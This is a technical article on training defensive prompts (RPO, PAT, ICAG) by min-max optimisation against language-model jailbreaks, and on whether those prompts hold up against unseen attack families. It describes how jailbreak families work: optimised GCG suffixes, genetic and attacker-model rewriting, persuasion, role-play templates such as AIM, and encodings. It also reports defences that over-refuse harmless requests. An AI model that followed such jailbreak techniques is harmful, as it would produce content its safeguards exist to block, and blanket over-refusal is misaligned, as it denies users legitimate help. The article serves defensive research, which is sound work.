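# Min-max training of defensive prompts against jailbreaks, and whether it carries over to unseen kinds of attack

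## What is a defensive prompt, and why train it against an attacker?

A defensive prompt is a short text, or a learned vector used in place of text, that a developer adds to a language model's input so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Companies already train their models to refuse, and that training works fairly well on requests that state their purpose plainly, but less well on jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to produce defensive prompts automatically by pitting a program that searches for working jailbreaks against one that searches for a prompt to stop them. The main open question is how much such a prompt helps against kinds of jailbreak that the search never produced.

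Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, give a compact definition of the attacker's task. Take a model LLM, a harmful goal $G$, and a judge that decides whether an answer fulfils the goal. The attacker must

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^{*} \ \text{ such that } \ \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True},$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{*}$ is the set of all token sequences of any length (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The definition puts no limit on what $P$ looks like. It may be fluent English, gibberish or code, and attackers have tried all of these.

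### The attack families

A few groups of attacks recur throughout the literature on defensive prompts. Attacks in one family share a method of construction.

- Optimised suffixes: GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps swapping tokens, guided by the model's own gradients, until the model becomes likely to open its answer with agreement.
- Genetic rewriting: AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, so that the results still read as language.
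- Rewriting by an attacker model: PAIR has a second language model revise the request repeatedly in light of the target's replies, and TAP organises the same process as a branching tree of attempts.
- Persuasion: PAP has a language model recast the request using a set of persuasive strategies.
- In-context examples: ICA puts a few demonstrations of harmful compliance in front of the request.
- Human-written templates: users paste the request into a ready-made frame, often a role-play, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompts that circulated online.
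- Encodings and rare languages: the attacker writes the request in Base64 (a scheme for writing data as plain characters) or in a language that is scarce in the model's training data.

The families differ greatly in what they require and which models they work on. GCG needs access to the model's weights, and *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. PAIR needs only the ability to send messages and read replies. In tests by Chao and colleagues, one popular human-written template succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open chat model with light safety training, but on none of those to Meta's Llama-2 or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

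Newer models can resist some attacks without any defence. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, ran nine attacks on undefended Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDAN succeeded on 76% of 50 requests, TAP on 40%, PAIR on 22% and GCG on none. A GCG success rate of zero on that model therefore doesn't show that a defence works, and the useful figure is how much the defence adds to the model's own resistance.

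### What a defensive prompt looks like, and why developers want one

The simplest defensive prompt is a reminder written by hand. Self-Reminder wraps the user's message in instructions to behave responsibly. ICD, a related defence, supplies example conversations in which the assistant refuses.

A second form is an optimised token string. A program finds it by trying token replacements and keeping those that make refusal more likely, and the result need not make sense to a human reader. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) presents RPO, which places the string after the user's message. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents PAT, which places the string before it.

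A defensive prompt can consist of learned vectors instead of tokens. A language model first converts each token into a vector of numbers, so a developer with access to the model's internals can insert their own vectors at that point and adjust them continuously by gradient descent. This is easier than searching over discrete tokens, but the vectors cannot be entered through an interface that accepts only text.

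All three forms are attractive because they leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning a large model on safety data takes a lot of computation, and Mo and colleagues give this as their reason for working on the prompt instead. Their finished prefix is 15 tokens long. In tests by Mia and colleagues on a Llama-3.1-8B system, Self-Reminder added one second to a response time of about 14 seconds, while SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the input, raised it to 59 seconds.

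In the same tests, RPO took about 150 seconds, which appears to contradict the claim that optimised prompts add almost no overhead. A short fixed suffix can hardly explain that much time. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, RPO more than doubled the response time even though the system processed fewer tokens than it did without a defence. This suggests that the delay came from how the test framework ran RPO, not from the length of the suffix.

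A defensive prompt can also be used on a model other than the one it was optimised on. A developer who builds on somebody else's closed model cannot retrain it, but can usually add text to its input. With both RPO and PAT, the developer optimises the prompt on open models, whose gradients are available, and then adds it to the closed model's input.

Hand-written prompts share these advantages, but the evidence suggests that their effect depends heavily on the model. On Llama-2-7B, Mo and colleagues found that Self-Reminder cut the average success rate of five attacks from 32.6% to 1.4%. On Vicuna-7B, all five success rates matched those of the undefended model to the percentage point. Such an exact match is odd, and may partly reflect how Mo and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, set up the baseline. Still, there is no particular reason to expect wording that works on one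 model to work on another, and an optimiser can fit the wording to the model being defended.

### Training against an attacker

If a developer optimises a prompt against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, attackers see the result and write different ones. Mazeika and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on a fixed set of harmful prompts and reported negative results.

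The alternative comes from image recognition. Neural networks that classify pictures make gross errors when somebody shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Madry and colleagues (2017) gave what became the standard defence, adversarial training, and wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

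Here $f_{\theta}$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an image from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the pixels, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets more wrong. The inner maximization finds, for each image, the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without moving any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimization then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the changed images. As the classifier improves, the changes found earlier stop working, so training alternates between the two steps, restarting the search for $\delta$ on each updated classifier.

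When adversarial training is applied to prompts, the model's parameters stay frozen and the defensive prompt takes the place of $\theta$. The inner loop searches for attacks that succeed against the current defensive prompt, and the outer loop changes the prompt in response to those attacks. Zhou and colleagues cite adversarial training as their motivation, and PAT also derives from it, but the two methods use different versions of the objective.

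Unlike a jailbreaker, an attacker in the image problem has a small, exactly defined set of options. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for the image dataset CIFAR-10, so no colour value may shift by more than 8 steps out of 255. Any attack within this limit comes from the same set that the inner loop searched in training.

Jailbreaks have no such limit. As Mazeika and colleagues stress, an attacker on a language model need not preserve the meaning or look of any original input, and can use any text that draws out the harmful answer. The "max" is therefore taken over every text that fits into the model's input, and no known search covers more than a small part of that set. GCG uses gradients to search for strings of tokens, while PAIR tries prompts that its attacker model comes up with. A defensive prompt trained on the attacks one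 method finds is not guaranteed to work against the other's.

### How researchers measure success

The standard figure is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a harmful behaviour $y$ and attack inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Lower is better for the defender.

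The measured success rate of an attack depends heavily on the judge, which decides whether each attempt worked. Early papers used string matching, which counted an attack as a success if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts with their answers, added 100 harmless examples, and tested six automated judges on the combined set. String matching agreed with the labels 56% of the time and flagged 64% of the harmless answers as harmful. Llama-3-70B, a general language model given suitable instructions, agreed 90.7% of the time, and GPT-4 90.3%. The judge that Mazeika and colleagues had trained for their own benchmark agreed 78.3% of the time on these examples, compared with 93.2% on their own validation set, largely because it flagged harmless answers as harmful.

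Measured attack success also depends on how many tokens the model may write before a string-matching judge checks the answer. Changing that limit can shift the result by up to 30% for the same attack on the same model. So an ASR of 5% in one paper and 15% in another may come from equally good defences.

Shared benchmarks reduce this problem. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them purely textual, and forbids tuning on the 410 in the test portion. It counts an attempt as a success even if the model does the harmful task badly. For example, code for a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, counts even if it would not run. JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, but it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, which matters for defensive prompts in particular. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan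 for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations.

The twins are used to measure the benign pass rate, the share of harmless requests, often ones that look harmful, that the defended model still answers. An ASR means little without this rate. Mia and colleagues tested two defences that brought ASR to 0% on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, but both also refused every harmless request. Smaller drops in the benign pass rate are more typical. Self-Reminder raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B, and only from 2.4% to 4.8% on Qwen3.5-4B.

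Models also differ in how often they refuse harmless requests before any defence is added. Undefended Llama-2 refused over 60% of the harmless counterparts to JailbreakBench's harmful requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. A low ASR on Llama-2 is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Some papers, including the one on PAT, report general tests of conversation and knowledge instead of a benign pass rate, but a model can do well on those tests and still refuse to answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

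Test results also depend on what the attacker knew about the defence. A static attack is prepared without reference to the defence being tested, for instance by collecting GCG suffixes that beat the bare model and replaying them with the defensive prompt in place. An adaptive attack is optimised against the defended system. Replaying takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, and Chao and colleagues evaluate defences this way while warning that it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. Many results tables obscure the fact that a suffix tuned to a bare model may fail merely because the new prompt disturbs it, and that half an hour of further tuning might restore it.

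Researchers also disagree about what a defender should withstand. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker keep trying jailbreaks until one works. Mo and colleagues regard robustness to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence as an ideal rather than a practical goal, and assume that key parts of the defence stay hidden.

### Four things that "unseen" can mean

Claims that a defensive prompt works on unseen attacks are common, and the word covers at least four different tests.

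- A new request: the method of attack is familiar, but the harmful goal was not in the training data.
- A new instance of a known family: training included GCG suffixes, and the test uses GCG suffixes from a fresh run.
- A new family, also called a held-out family: training included only GCG, say, and the test uses persuasion or role-play.
- A new target model: the developer trained the prompt on one model and attaches it to another.

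A test can combine several of these kinds of novelty, and success with one implies little about the rest. Mo and colleagues describe AutoDAN and PAIR as unseen because they belong to different families from the GCG-type attacks used to train PAT. They also test on a new target model by attaching a prefix from an open model to a closed one.

Even a test on new requests is not clear-cut, because some may be rewordings of requests the defence was trained on. PAT takes its 25 harmful training requests from AdvBench, in which Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after merging entries that ask for the same thing in different words.

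The boundaries between attack families are also blurry. TAP is closely related to PAIR, so training a defensive prompt against one and testing it on the other is closer to testing it on a new instance of the same family than on a new family. AutoDAN evolves its attacks from human-written templates, so a defensive prompt trained against those templates has already been exposed to the text AutoDAN starts from.

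## What exactly do the attacker and the defender optimise?

RPO and PAT both measure success with the model's probabilities. The attacker searches for an input that makes the model likely to start its answer by agreeing, and the defender searches for a prompt that makes the model likely to start by refusing.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. Both methods use the negative logarithm of that product as their loss:

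$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is everything in the model's input. The loss is zero when the model is certain to write $y$, and it grows without limit as the probability of $y$ approaches zero.

### The RPO objective

Zhou and colleagues start from a harmful instruction $\hat{x}$. Let $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$ be the set of jailbroken versions of it, $d$ the defensive suffix, $y^{\text{yes}}$ an answer that complies and $y^{\text{no}}$ an answer that refuses. The inner problem picks the jailbroken version that makes compliance most likely:

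$$\tilde{x}^{*}(d) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{A}(\hat{x})} \; -\log p(y^{\text{yes}} \mid \tilde{x}, d)$$

The outer problem picks the suffix that makes refusal most likely on that version:

$$\min_{d} \; -\log p\big(y^{\text{no}} \mid \tilde{x}^{*}(d), d\big)$$

The formula in the RPO paper omits the defensive suffix $d$, which appears only in the algorithm. The algorithm uses a 20-token suffix, sums the outer loss over 25 instructions, and solves the inner problem by choosing an attack for each instruction separately. As defined, $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x})$ contains every change that fits into the model's input, but in the algorithm it contains only the output of three attack methods.

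Zhou and colleagues define $y^{\text{yes}}$ as the answer that a reward model of human preferences would score lowest, and $y^{\text{no}}$ as the one it would score highest. The reward model is theoretical and nobody computes it, so a developer must supply actual strings to run the optimisation. For GCG, the usual choice is a short affirmative opening.

### The PAT objective

In PAT the attacker controls a suffix $a$ of 20 tokens and the defender a prefix $d$. Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be harmful requests, and let $b_1, \dots, b_m$ be harmless questions with known good answers $r_1, \dots, r_m$. Mo and colleagues solve

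$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{m} -\log p(y_j^{\text{yes}} \mid d, g_j, a)$$

$$d^{*} = \arg\min_{d} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[ -\alpha \log p(r_j \mid d, b_j) \; - \; (1-\alpha) \log p(y_j^{\text{no}} \mid d, g_j, a) \Big]$$

For a request about bombs, $y^{\text{yes}}$ is "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" and $y^{\text{no}}$ is "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request." In the experiments, Mo and colleagues gave the model the undisguised requests and used its replies as the refusals.

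The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much harmless questions count in the defender's objective. At $\alpha = 0$ only refusal counts, and a prefix that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly. When Mo and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Vicuna-7B, smaller values gave lower attack success but also lower scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge.

Unlike PAT, RPO has no benign term. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, RPO's suffix lowered Vicuna-13B's score from 6.57 to 5.96, while PAT's prefix raised Vicuna-7B's from 6.55 to 6.68. The benign term may well explain the difference, though the two papers used different sizes of Vicuna. The term probably helps less with harmless requests that look harmful, because PAT's benign questions are ordinary Bing search queries.

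PAT's attacker also has a harder task than RPO's, because it must find one suffix that works on all 25 harmful requests at once. The best single suffix for a batch can never do better on average than the best suffix for each request. The prefix is therefore trained against a weaker attacker than the one in the formula for images.

Mo and colleagues call their method "min-min" because both players minimise a loss, but later in the paper they write "min-max". Zhou and colleagues write "minimax" and then describe an inner and an outer minimisation. Minimising a loss is the same as maximising its negative, so the label matters less than whether the attacker's and defender's losses are opposites.

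### Two losses that are not opposites

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard objective for images. The attacker and the defender share one loss, so whatever one gains the other loses (a zero-sum game).

RPO and PAT would behave the same way if a model could only ever answer $y^{\text{yes}}$ or $y^{\text{no}}$. The two probabilities would then add up to 1, and the attack with the lowest loss on the compliant answer would always have the highest loss on the refusal. But a model can write a great many other things. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which two attacks face the same defensive prompt:

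| | Probability of $y^{\text{yes}}$ | Probability of $y^{\text{no}}$ | Probability of anything else | Attacker's loss | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Attack B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.61 | 3.00 |

The inner loop chooses attack A, which has the lower attacker's loss. A true min-max would choose B, which almost eliminates refusal. The outer loop then trains the defensive prompt against an attack that the model already refuses 60% of the time, and B stays as effective as before.

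PAT's benign term does not cause this, because the attacker's suffix never appears in the harmless questions. The term therefore has the same value for every attack and cannot change which attack is worst.

Choosing A is a mistake if, in the other 75% of cases under B, the model gives harmful instructions without announcing them, because B is then far more dangerous. If the model writes nonsense in those cases, the inner loop's choice of A was correct, and a true min-max would have wasted effort on B.

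One can make this more precise with two assumptions: an answer that opens with $y^{\text{yes}}$ always turns out harmful, and an answer that opens with $y^{\text{no}}$ never does. Then

$$p(y^{\text{yes}}) \;\le\; P(\text{harmful answer}) \;\le\; 1 - p(y^{\text{no}}) \;\le\; -\log p(y^{\text{no}})$$

Under these assumptions, A produces harm between 30% and 40% of the time, and B between 20% and 95%. The attacker in RPO and PAT raises the lower bound on harm, and the defender reduces the upper bound.

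In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) make a good case for giving the players different objectives in this way. They argue that the usual shared loss, cross-entropy, is a poor objective for the attacker even in image classification. It is an upper bound on the classifier's error, so an attack can raise it a great deal without causing an error.

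Their example has two attacks on a classifier with $K$ classes. The first spreads the probability almost evenly over all the classes, leaving the correct class slightly ahead. The second splits almost all the probability between two classes, with the wrong one slightly ahead. Only the second fools the classifier, but with 1,000 classes the first has a loss of about 6.9 and the second about 0.7, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first, which fails.

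Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which some wrong class outscores the right one, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 images, this gave robustness comparable to standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images falls as training continues.

So using two losses is not a defect in itself, and weight-level adversarial training of language models does it too. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, by Fu, Ding and colleagues, the attacker minimises the loss on a harmful target and the model trains on a benign response. But with images, if any allowed change can fool the classifier, the change with the largest margin does. The probability of an agreeing phrase gives no such guarantee, because an attack on a language model can succeed completely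 while the probability of "Sure, here is" stays close to zero.

### What an opening phrase misses

A fixed phrase is a convenient target because the model can score it in one pass, with gradients, without writing an answer for a judge to read. The opening also influences everything after it, since the model continues from what it has already written. Still, transcripts in the RPO and PAT papers contradict both assumptions above.

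Harmful replies often don't begin with the expected agreeing phrase. One of the attacks Zhou and colleagues train on is AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian"), a role-play template that tells the model to begin every reply with "AIM:". If the model obeys, the attack has worked, even though the probability of a standard agreeing phrase at the start may be tiny. In a transcript from Mo and colleagues, ChatGPT responds to a GCG attack with the title of a guide to urban chaos, followed immediately by the chapters.

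This could explain a weakness in RPO's results. Its suffix cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 82% to 16%, but AIM's only from 79% to 70%, although both attacks were in its training set. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's light safety training is the cause. Another possibility is that the inner loop rarely selected AIM. RPO trained its suffix on Llama-2-7B, where AIM succeeded on none of the requests, and the template's required opening would have made AIM less likely to be selected anyway. Logging how often the inner loop selected each attack would help distinguish the two explanations.

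A response can also begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a jailbreak that asks for two answers, one in the model's normal voice and one from an unrestricted character. The model objects in the first and writes the requested fake news in the second. A loss that scores only the opening could treat this response as a good result for the defender.

The reverse error also occurs. When Zhou and colleagues let PAIR adapt to the finished suffix, some of the answers it obtained agreed to the request but were harmless or irrelevant. An attacker who optimises for agreement can use up attempts on inputs that produce such answers.

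The refusal loss also depends on the exact wording of the target. If $y^{\text{no}}$ is "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request", a model that replies "I can't help with that" has refused but still gets a high refusal loss. Taking the target from the model's own replies, as Mo and colleagues do, should reduce this problem on the model used for training. It helps less when a developer moves the prefix to another model that words its refusals differently.

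PAT's training target also overlaps with its test. For GCG, AutoDAN and ICA, Mo and colleagues scored answers by string matching, and their list of refusal phrases includes "I am sorry", "Hello" and "It seems". A prefix trained to produce "I am sorry" will do well on that measure even if something harmful follows. The effect is probably not large, because for PAIR and TAP they used GPT-4 as the judge and found success rates of only 1% and 2% on Vicuna-7B. But that scoring was also lenient to the defence, since an attack counted as successful only if it scored 10 out of 10.

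### The order of play

In deployment the defender moves first. A developer fixes a prompt, and attackers then try inputs against it for as long as they like. A good prompt is one that leaves even the best reply to it weak, and this is why the maximum stands inside the minimum. Swapping the order can only make the defence look better. For any success rate $S(d,a)$ of attack $a$ against prompt $d$,

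$$\max_{a} \min_{d} S(d,a) \;\le\; \min_{d} \max_{a} S(d,a)$$

On the left, the defender sees the attack before choosing a prompt. The gap can be large, as in this invented case with three prompts and two attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Prompt 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A developer who must commit to one prompt should choose prompt 3. Suppose instead that the players take turns during training, each making the best reply to the other's last move. The attacker answers prompt 1 with attack 2, the defender switches to prompt 2, the attacker switches to attack 1, and the defender returns to prompt 1. Training repeats this cycle and never tries prompt 3, because prompt 3 is not the best reply to either attack alone.

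Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although the game they study has a unique stable solution, which is robust.

PAT alternates in smaller steps, changing some tokens of the attack suffix and then some tokens of the prefix in each of 100 epochs. It may therefore settle on a compromise in cases where full best responses would cycle, but nothing in its objective ensures this. The algorithm also ends by updating the prefix, so training never optimises an attack against the prefix it returns.

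RPO's attacker comes closer to responding fully to the defender, because GCG and PAIR run against the current suffix before the inner loop selects the best attack. However, the loop makes this selection only every 50 steps, and in between, the suffix changes while the attacks stay the same.

### Why Danskin's theorem does not apply

For images, the usual justification for this kind of training is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967 about functions of the form $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta} g(\theta, \delta)$. The set of possible $\delta$ must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and $g$ must have a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously. If exactly one attack $\delta^{*}$ attains the maximum, then

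$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta}\, g(\theta, \delta^{*})$$

To improve the worst case, a developer can therefore find the worst attack, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step on it.

When several attacks tie for worst, the theorem does not guarantee that the gradient at just one of them gives a direction that lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that any one of these gradients does, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which following such a direction fails to lower the maximum, however small the step.

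For example, suppose a defence has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, both currently zero, and two attacks have losses $2u + v$ and $-u + v$. The gradient for the first attack is $(2, 1)$, so training against it moves the parameters along $(-2, -1)$. A step of size $t$ lowers the first loss by $5t$ but raises the second by $t$, so the maximum rises from 0 to $t$. Moving along $(0, -1)$ would have lowered both losses.

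Latorre and colleagues propose combining the gradients of several attacks to find such a direction. In the example, weighting the gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ by one third and two thirds gives $(0, 1)$, and moving in the opposite direction, $(0, -1)$, helps. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same correction for text models with a finite set of attacks.

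Defensive prompts have further difficulties. The first is that $\theta$ is now a string of tokens, which cannot be changed in small steps. (Discrete attacks are no obstacle, because the set of strings up to a given length is finite and therefore compact.) RPO and PAT use gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then compute the actual loss for a sample of them. This guards against misleading gradients on the current attacks, but it does not check whether other attacks become stronger, and they may. Using learned vectors instead of tokens would at least make small steps possible again.

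The use of two losses causes trouble even for learned vectors. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{no}}$ for the refusal loss and $a^{*}(d)$ for the attacker's choice against prompt $d$, and treat both as continuous for the sake of argument. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dd}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{no}}\big(d, a^{*}(d)\big) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{no}}}{\partial d} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{no}}}{\partial a}\,\frac{d a^{*}}{d d}$$

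The second term describes how the attack shifts when the defence changes. It is generally nonzero because $a^{*}$ minimises the loss on the compliant answer instead of maximising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{no}}$. The term would vanish if $a^{*}$ were an unconstrained maximum of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{no}}$, where that loss has zero gradient in $a$. RPO and PAT omit the term because they hold the attack fixed during the outer step.

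Finally, the theorem assumes that the search finds the strongest attack, but it usually finds only a fairly strong one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the gradient at a weaker attack can even be zero, so training stops while stronger attacks remain. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an approximate search, but reports that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against the type of change used in training.

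How much the approximation weakens the defence depends on the search. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for CIFAR-10 on attacks that take a single gradient step. It classified 90.9% of images correctly under those attacks, but 0.0% under an attack that took seven smaller steps.

The approximation looked safe with the stronger search. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a better attack of the same kind would be hard to find. Jailbreak searches don't give such consistent results. When Mia and colleagues tested one undefended model, GCG never succeeded and AutoDAN usually did, so the best attack that one method finds may be much weaker than the worst attack the model can face.

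## How does the inner loop find attacks, and does regenerating them help?

RPO, PAT and the In-Context Adversarial Game (ICAG) search for training attacks in different ways, but all three repeat the search as the defensive prompt changes. Repeating it takes time, and there is little evidence that it gives a better prompt than training on a good set of attacks collected once.

### RPO reruns known attacks and keeps the strongest

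RPO takes its attacks from GCG, PAIR and human-written templates from the website Jailbreak Chat. Every 50 steps, the inner loop does the following for each of the 25 training instructions:

1. It adds the current defensive suffix to the instruction.
2. It runs GCG and PAIR afresh with that suffix in place. The GCG search ends when it gets past the suffix or uses up a fixed compute budget.
3. It puts the instruction into the human-written templates, whose wording never changes.
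4. It keeps the candidate with the lowest attacker's loss.

The outer loop then trains the suffix on the 25 winning attacks until the next refresh. A full run of 500 steps has ten refreshes, which use 250 GCG searches and 250 PAIR searches in total.

Generating attacks takes a lot of compute, so Zhou and colleagues don't refresh them more often. But if the outer loop replaces one token per step, it can rewrite the whole 20-token suffix more than twice between refreshes, so it probably spends part of each interval training against attacks that no longer work. The last refresh comes at step 450 (counting from zero), and the inner loop never attacks the suffix the algorithm returns.

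The stopping rule also affects how strong the attacks are. A search that stops at its first success returns an attack that only just works, while a longer search might have found a much stronger one. Adversarial training on images usually runs a fixed number of steps instead, raising the loss as far as it can.

The notation in RPO's pseudocode is almost certainly loose, so the description in the text is a better guide for reimplementing the method. Taken literally, the pseudocode overwrites each instruction with its attacked version, and the second refresh would then attack a prompt that already contains a jailbreak.

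### PAT updates one shared attack string

PAT trains against a single suffix, which its attacker uses for every harmful request. In each epoch, the attacker uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacement tokens for each position, tries 512 random replacements from the shortlists, and keeps the version with the lowest total loss. The defender then updates its prefix in a similar way.

The attacker gets few moves. As Mo and colleagues describe the procedure, it makes one replacement per epoch, so over 100 epochs each of the string's 20 positions changes five times on average. (One could also read their pseudocode as allowing a replacement at every position in every epoch, which would be 20 times as many.)

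PAT's search always continues from the previous string. This takes little compute and keeps the attack closely matched to the current prefix, but it also keeps the search near that string. If a completely different string would beat the prefix, a sequence of single-token changes may never reach it, because each change has to look good by itself.

An attack can be much weaker when it has to use the same string for every request. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024) tested GCG on undefended models with shared and separate suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, a shared suffix succeeded on 55.2% of the requests used to optimise it, while separate suffixes succeeded on 99.1%. On Llama-2-7B, a shared suffix succeeded on 0.3% and separate suffixes on 23.7%. If PAT's attacker were as weak as that shared suffix on Llama-2-7B, the prefix would have had almost no successful attacks to train on. However,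 Mo and colleagues reached 36% with GCG on the same undefended model, so the success rate evidently depends heavily on the exact set-up.

### ICAG has a language model rewrite failed attacks

In *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) use language models to write both the attacks and the defensive prompt in ordinary English. Writing the defence requires no gradients, so the method also works on closed models such as GPT-3.5. (The first author is a different Zhou from the one who led the work on RPO.)

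Training starts from 80 human-written jailbreak templates, each combined with the same harmful request. One round of the inner loop goes as follows:

1. The defended model answers all the attacks, and a judge model, Llama-3-8B, sorts them into successes and failures.
2. For each failure, a similarity search finds the five closest successes and picks one of them at random.
3. The attacker model, GPT-3.5, compares the pair and writes a general rule about why one worked and the other did not. It adds the rule to a running list or uses it to edit an existing one, and the list stops growing at about ten rules.
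4. The attacker model rewrites the failed attack using one of the rules, with the successful attack as an example. It makes up to three attempts.
5. Separately, AutoDAN evolves more attacks on six other harmful requests.

The successful rewrites, the attacks that worked from the start, and the AutoDAN attacks all go to the defender and also form the starting set for the next round.

Step 3 is the main difference from PAIR, in which the attacker model tries to improve a failed prompt without a successful one to compare it with. Zhou, Han and colleagues argue that a language model knows little about how to write jailbreaks, so it needs examples of what works. Their attacker, GPT-3.5, is itself safety-trained. Its instructions include a slot for a GCG suffix, presumably because it would otherwise refuse to help.

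The defender works similarly. For each successful attack, an assistant model writes a milder version that the defended model refuses, compares the two, and proposes one new safety instruction. It then checks whether the instruction stops the original attack. If not, it tries again, up to three times. The assistant also studies harmless requests that the defended model wrongly refused, taken from 50 XSTest prompts set aside for training. Finally, it merges the instructions that worked into a list of rules, which becomes the system prompt for the next round.

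If the defender fails to stop an attack in three attempts, it discards that attack. This is a strange choice for a method modelled on adversarial training, where a min-max objective gives all the weight to the attack that the defence handles worst. ICAG instead draws its rules only from attacks that a single extra instruction could stop.

### How much searching each method does

| | RPO | PAT | ICAG |
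|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests used in the search | 25 | 25 | 1 for rewriting, 6 for AutoDAN |
| When the search runs | Every 50 of 500 steps | In each of 100 epochs | In each of 10 rounds |
| Search each time | One GCG and one PAIR search per request | 512 candidate replacements | Up to 3 rewrites per failed attack, plus AutoDAN |
| Attacks passed to the defender | The strongest for each request | One shared string | All that succeed |
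| Stated cost | "A few hours" | Hardware only (A100 cards) | 1 to 2 hours per round on an RTX 3090 |

RPO's stated training time of "a few hours" suggests that its GCG searches were much shorter than the 20 minutes per attack that Mazeika and colleagues report. At 20 minutes each, RPO's 250 searches would take 83 hours. If "a few hours" means five, and the searches ran one after another on one GPU, each took at most 72 seconds, and less once the time for PAIR and for updating the suffix is subtracted.

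Early stopping probably does not explain the difference. RPO trains on Llama-2-7B, which resists GCG well (the attack succeeded on 2% of JailbreakBench requests and 31.9% of HarmBench requests without a defence), so most searches would have used their full budget. Running several GPUs in parallel would explain some of it. Still, the GCG inside RPO is probably much weaker than the GCG used to test defences. Zhou and colleagues also estimate that producing an RPO suffix takes about an eighth of the computation needed for a GCG suffix, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of full GCG searches inside the loop.

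ICAG's ten rounds come to between 10 and 20 hours on a consumer graphics card, not counting whatever the calls to GPT-3.5 cost.

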